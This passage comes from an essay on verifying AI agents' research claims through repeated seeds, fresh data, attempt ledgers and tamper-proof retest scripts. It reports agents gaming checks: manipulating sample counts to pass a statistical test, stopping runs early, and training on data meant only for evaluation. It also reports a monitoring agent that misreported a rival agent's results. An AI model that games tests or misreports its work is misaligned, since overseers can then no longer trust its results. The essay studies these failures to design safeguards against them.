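This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. The company would need four runs of each method to detect a four-point gain, 16 for two points and 64 for one point. For coding agents, *SERA* (2026) measured a typical standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points between repeated evaluations, and recommends scepticism about gains below two or three points based on three seeds.

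Repeating a training run with new seeds can also show that a method's low score was bad luck. An early draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) based a conclusion on one training run that scored 0 out of 14. When the researchers repeated the same training with five seeds, the success rate ranged from 0 to 86%, and they withdrew the conclusion.

The retest works no matter how many attempts came before it, even if the ledger is incomplete, as long as retesting does not become another search. If the agent retests forty useless methods and reports any that pass at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 87%. At the 0.1% level, the chance is 4%. The company should therefore limit the number of retests, or use a stricter significance level if it allows many.

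### New data as well as new seeds

Retraining with new seeds tests whether the method would produce a good model again, while testing the agent's existing model on new data shows whether that model is good. The two results can differ after a lucky training run.

Testing on new data matters most when the agent chose its result using a small sample. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a program searched for better instructions for a research agent by comparing candidates on 24 tasks. On 500 new tasks about other topics, the winning instructions raised the average score from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain was real but smaller than on the original 24 tasks, and the researchers attribute the difference to choosing the winner from a small sample with a noisy judge.

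The new data must also come from the conditions the result is meant to apply to, such as a later year. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had coding agents improve a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. The agents tested their changes on flights from 2006. On a million other flights from 2006, which the agents never saw, the programs that followed the task's data rules raised the AUROC by 0.028 on average, and none did worse than the original program. On a million flights from 2007, the average gain was only 0.009, and 33 of the 446 programs did worse than the original.

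Lucky selection explains little of this drop, because the programs ranked almost identically on the agents' own test data and on the unseen 2006 flights. Most of the improvement was specific to 2006, for reasons the researchers did not test. A company that tested only on unseen flights from the same year would have expected about three times the gain it got.

Testing on fresh data can miss some kinds of unearned success. In one group of 312 runs, ten programs broke the rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation, and the seven highest-scoring programs were among them. Rule-breaking programs still led the ranking on the 2007 flights, perhaps because the extra data improved their predictions. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore advise rejecting such programs before comparing scores.

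An overseer can also ask a fresh agent to reproduce the work without seeing the data used for selection. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), agents told to maximise a validation score whatever it took often overfitted their work to the validation data, and the excess gains disappeared when fresh agents reproduced the work from a short description. However, an agent can't learn from data it isn't allowed to see, and once it has used a score on that data to choose its next step, the data is no longer a fresh test.

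### A public contest with a stricter bar

Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for AI research, combined several of these measures in a study published in August 2026. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by agents built on 18 models. Each agent had to train a small language model to a prediction error of 3.28 on unseen text in as few training steps as possible. Each run used eight GPUs and lasted up to eight days.

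In earlier runs, agents had manipulated the number of samples to pass the statistical test and had stopped some training runs too early, so the company took away their control over the test. To claim a record, an agent must now start a script that trains its recipe eight times, using fixed seeds the agent can't change. The script saves the exact code and all eight results. A separate program, which the agent also can't change, accepts the claim only if the average error is below 3.27859. Because this threshold is slightly below the target of 3.28, a recipe that only matches the target has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck.

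The public leaderboard for this task had accepted a tuned baseline at 3,250 steps. Under the stricter bar, the baseline needed 3,290 steps, which is the fair comparison because the agents had to meet that bar too. The best recipe from Kimi K2.7 took 3,240 steps, 50 fewer than the corrected baseline but only 10 fewer than the old one. Claude Fable 5 had the best result, at 2,726 steps.

The one-in-a-thousand figure applies to each claim, so the number of claims still matters. Prime Intellect published a ledger of individual runs and the agents' transcripts, so outsiders can examine the search behind each record.

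The archive of a smaller experiment from May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, shows what such a ledger can contain. Each entry gives a training run's final error, its number of steps and the step at which it reached the target, and most entries link to the code. The company exported 10,428 of the 10,485 runs in the inventory. The other 57 lacked a record of where their settings were stored. The archive lists them in a separate file, so readers can see how few runs were omitted and why.

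### Discoveries, missing entries and week-long runs

Vaccaro proposes letting researchers explore freely as long as they label the results as exploratory and preregister a separate test of anything promising. This responds to the objection that nobody can specify open-ended work in advance because finding the right question is part of the job. A plan can also have stages, such as making the questions harder if the model gets over 90% right in a pilot. Fujimura's agents marked 54 of the 83 claims in their final papers as exploratory.

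This answer works only if a second test is possible. A company choosing how to enter a market may get only one chance, so the agent's explanation of a success would remain exploratory. Plans can also go wrong, and Vaccaro accepts changes if the researcher discloses and justifies them. Fujimura, who needed that allowance, had registered a plan to count five runs after a pilot. After seeing the results of three, Fujimura decided to count the pilot and skip the last run, and reported this as a deviation, so readers can at least take it into account.

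Another objection is that a ledger can omit attempts. In the May experiment described in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), a Claude agent that monitored progress listed the rival Codex agent's best result as 3,027 steps, although Codex had already reached 2,949. The monitor left out the better run because Codex had not yet committed it to the shared records. Nobody had set that condition, and the monitor did not apply it consistently to the other agent. Claude also reported that Codex had never repeated its experiments with several seeds, when Codex had done so under file names that Claude did not recognise.

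The software that starts the training runs should therefore write the ledger, and the overseer should count attempts from the ledger instead of an agent's summary. An agent that finds a way to train models outside that software can still hide attempts. Even then, the retest protects the company, because hidden attempts don't make five new runs more likely to score well by chance.

The most serious objection to retesting is the compute it requires, but how much that matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. To check a discovery, the company needs to repeat only the final recipe, not the search that found it. One training run takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *the era of (auto) research* (Bakouch, 2026), a talk about the Prime Intellect experiments. Eight runs therefore take between two and three hours, compared with up to eight days for the agent's search.

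The company can also take the retest runs from the existing budget. If the agent searches with 35 of its 40 runs and keeps five for retesting, the expected best score among equally good attempts falls by only about 0.1 points. Testing in stages saves more runs. The stronger agents in the August experiment tried borderline recipes on three seeds and ran all eight only when the result seemed worth it.

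If a single training run takes a week, even five repeats may be impractical. The company could repeat the comparison with smaller models, although a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. It could also test the finished model on new data, which usually takes much less computing than training another. If it can do neither, it should describe its finding as one result from one run, with no estimate of how much luck contributed.

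Measuring how good an agent is at research requires repeating the search. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, continued the most promising one after about 24 hours, and ranked the models by their best results. At the 24-hour point, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best of three would be about 40 steps better than that model's average run. The recipes still passed a strict test, but someone who rents one of these models for a single week-long run should expect a somewhat worse result than the one used to rank it.
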